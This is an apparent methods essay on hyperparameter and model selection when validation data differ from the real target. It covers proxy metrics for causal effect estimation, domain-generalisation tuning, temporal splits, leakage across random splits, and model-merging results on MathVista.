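The goal of causal effect estimation is to estimate how much a treatment changes a particular person's outcome. The effect is the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it, and no one observes both for the same person. A validation split therefore contains outcomes but no true effects.

The obvious substitute is to check how well a model predicts the observed outcomes. Suppose two models make the same errors for everyone:

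| Model | Error in outcome with treatment | Error in outcome without treatment | Mean squared error on observed outcomes | Error in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Validation on observed outcomes selects Q, although P gets every effect right. It would still select Q with a million more patients.

Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, measured how much performance is lost by using such substitutes on four benchmarks, mostly with simulated or otherwise known effects. They combined seven estimation methods with various learning algorithms and hyperparameters, then compared the models chosen by each substitute with those chosen by an oracle that picks the model with the lowest test error, which is impossible in real use.

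The substitutes included error on observed outcomes and three metrics designed for causal effects. Matching compares each person with a similar person who received the other treatment. Plug-in validation fits a second effect model to the validation data and treats its predictions as the truth. The R-score measures how well the predicted effects explain the part of the outcomes that people's characteristics don't explain.

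| Benchmark | Error of the oracle's choice | Regret, observed outcomes | Regret, matching | Regret, plug-in | Regret, R-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP (childcare and test scores) | 0.585 | 0.201 | 0.133 | 0.756 | 0.910 |
| Twins (birth weight and mortality) | 0.317 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| News (device and reading experience) | 1.540 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 1.378 | 0.064 |
| Jobs (training and employment) | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.113 |

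The error is the root mean squared error of individual effects, except on Jobs, where it is the risk of a policy that treats everyone with a positive predicted effect. Matching uses one neighbour. The plug-in and R-score columns use the kernel ridge regression versions, and other versions gave quite different results. The observed-outcome column covers only three of the seven estimation methods, because not all of the others predict outcomes.

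No substitute is best in every case. The choice of substitute hardly matters on Twins, while on Jobs selecting with any of them gives roughly twice the oracle's risk. Part of the oracle's lead is luck, as with other choices made on test data. This is clearest for average effects, where the oracle's error rounds to 0.000 on all four benchmarks, because with so many candidates some will get the average almost exactly right by chance.

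Good rank agreement didn't guarantee a good choice either. On IHDP, matching and the plug-in ranked the candidates about equally well (correlations of 0.90 and 0.88 with the true error), but the model chosen by the plug-in had nearly twice the error of the one chosen by matching.

Plug-in validation is also circular, because the second effect model has its own hyperparameters and there are no true effects to tune them on. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a policy takes many actions in sequence. Weighted estimates avoid those hyperparameters, but their variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

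*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) suggests using error on observed outcomes only to discard clearly bad models, then choosing among the rest by the estimated value of the treatment policy each would produce. This at least ties the validation score more closely to the decision doctors have to make.

The model that does best on benchmarks with known effects may not be the best one to use on real data. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 estimators on 112 data sets with simulated outcomes and five real data sets. On the simulated data, the estimator that predicted individual effects most accurately had an average rank between 10th and 13th on three measures of how well it identified the people who benefit most, while a random pick would average 10th.

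That result covers only a few families of benchmarks, and the three measures didn't agree closely with one another either. The average Kendall coefficient among them was 0.36, compared with 0.26 between them and the measures that use both simulated outcomes. None of the top three estimators on simulated data, ranked by the measures that require known effects, was in the top three on real data. Nobody knows the individual effects in the real data, so we can't tell from this disagreement which ranking is right.

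### Tuning for an unfamiliar population

Validation and test scores can also use the same metric on different kinds of data. Domain generalisation tries to train models that work on kinds of data absent from training, such as sketches when the training images are photos and paintings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for selecting its hyperparameters. In their tests on seven data sets, carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best specialised methods.

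Researchers still select hyperparameters using rules that measure different things. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes three: validating on the training domains, on the test domain, or on a domain that is neither. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses the test domain and compares this to "consulting an oracle". *PEER pressure* (2025) also tunes on test data, but considers an alternative that simulates a new domain by altering the source images. Results tuned on the test domain show what a method could achieve with labelled examples from that domain, which a user facing an unseen domain doesn't have.

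Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether withholding an entire training domain for validation, which seems more realistic, works better than pooling examples from all training domains. The tests used images in different styles and product reviews. Across 14 target domains, withholding whole domains improved accuracy by an average of 0.097 points over pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. Accuracy was higher on five targets and lower on nine. The interval includes both a useful gain and a similar loss, so the study shows only that withholding whole domains brought no reliable benefit here.

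Withholding domains may not help much, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one configuration is 2 points better than another on average over many domains, but the difference varies between domains with a standard deviation of 3 points. With unlimited data from three source domains, the configuration that is better on average would have the higher validation score 88% of the time. It would be better in only 75% of new domains, so even someone who knew the true average would choose the worse configuration for a quarter of them.

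Under the same assumptions, an estimate from the three source domains of the difference between the two configurations in a new domain has a standard error of 3.5 points, however many examples the source domains contain. If the configurations are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions, about 83 labelled questions from the new domain would give the same standard error. A small sample from the new domain can therefore give a more accurate estimate than any amount of data from a few other domains.

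*Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) selected hyperparameters by validating on a withheld training domain, which missed settings with higher test accuracy, especially for methods designed to correct for differences between domains. Some of the difference may be luck, but many of the settings for the proposed method exceeded 90% accuracy, so a better selection rule might well have found a more accurate one.

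Changes in data over time can have a similar effect. *TabReD* (2024) found that model types ranked differently on random test sets than on test sets from a later period. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) trains on the most recent data available and validates on data from an earlier period, about as far in time from the training data as the test data are. This split and a random split improved performance by similar amounts, but the random split raised the standard deviation of the scores by 154%, compared with 17% for the split by date.

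A configuration chosen on validation data can still be a good choice after the data changes, as results on the rebuilt ImageNet test set showed. The change can alter which configuration is best only if it affects some configurations more than others.

### Agreement that comes too easily

A random split can make validation scores match test scores more closely than they match scores in later use, because both parts of the split share the same benchmark's sources, question style and scoring. Their agreement is evidence about performance on new questions from that benchmark, but provides little evidence about other tasks.

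Agreement between validation and test scores is even less informative when related items appear in both splits. MathVerse, one of the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used, presents each mathematics problem in several versions, which vary in how much information the text and the diagram contain. They don't mention keeping the versions of a problem together in their random 20–80 split, so they probably split by item. If each problem has six versions, about 67% of test items would then have at least one other version in the validation split.

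A merge that happens to suit a problem shared by both splits would score higher on both. In the earlier example with 180 validation and 720 test questions, the correlation between the leaders' validation and test scores was 0.15. If shared problems gave the two sampling errors a correlation of only 0.18, the correlation between the scores would rise to 0.29. The validation split would then look more useful, but it would be no better for choosing a merge for new problems.

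MathVista, another benchmark in the study, shows how a narrow score can hide losses elsewhere. For their merges with a mathematics model, Xu and colleagues reported separate results for the maths questions and for the general questions, which depend more on reading the image. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Overall score | General questions correct, out of 365 | Maths questions correct, out of 435 |
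|---|---|---|---|
| Unmerged base model | 36.00 | 178 | 110 |
| DARE | 36.12 | 176 | 113 |
| Task Arithmetic | 34.75 | 162 | 116 |
| TIES | 32.25 | 150 | 108 |
| RegMean | 30.88 | 129 | 118 |
| NaN | 29.62 | 134 | 103 |

Seven of the eight merged models in the full results scored below the base model overall. Two of those seven, Task Arithmetic and RegMean, scored above the base model on the maths questions. Anyone who looked only at maths would have preferred them, even though RegMean answered 49 fewer general questions correctly than the base model.

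The maths gains are also small, at six and eight questions. If a merged model and the base model differ on whether they get 20% of the maths questions right, the standard error of the net change is about nine questions, so these gains could easily be chance. RegMean's loss on general questions is far too large to be chance. DARE leads overall by a single question, and its maths score here is 25.98, whereas the main results give 29.0 for what appears to be the same model pair and subset.

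These results show that a larger set of maths questions would not have revealed the main problem. But the results are about whether to merge at all. They don't show that different merging coefficients would have avoided the losses, and RegMean had no coefficients to tune.

### Matching the split to the claim

The right split depends on what someone wants to claim about the chosen configuration.

| Claim | Suitable validation and test data | Main cost |
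|---|---|---|
| It works on new problems or people | Keep all versions of a problem, or all records from a person, on the same side | Fewer independent examples |
| It will work in the future | Split by date, with a gap like the one in real use | Older data for training or validation |
| It works at a new hospital or website | Hold out whole sources, preferably many | Noisy results when there are few sources |
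| It improves one skill without harming others | Add a second benchmark for the other skills | More model runs and a trade-off to settle |

Keeping related items in the same split makes the test fairer but the scores noisier. If m items share a problem and their results have a correlation of r, n items give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. With six versions per problem and a correlation of 0.5, 180 questions are equivalent to only about 51 independent ones. For the same number of questions, it is better to validate on one version each of 180 different problems and keep the other versions of those problems out of the test split.

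Anyone who adds a second benchmark has to decide, before looking at the scores, how much loss on it is acceptable. For example, they could choose the merge with the best maths score among those that lose no more than 1 point on general questions. Checking such a limit takes many questions. A fifth of MathVista contains only about 91 general questions, so if exactly one of two models is right on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.7 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,000 questions.
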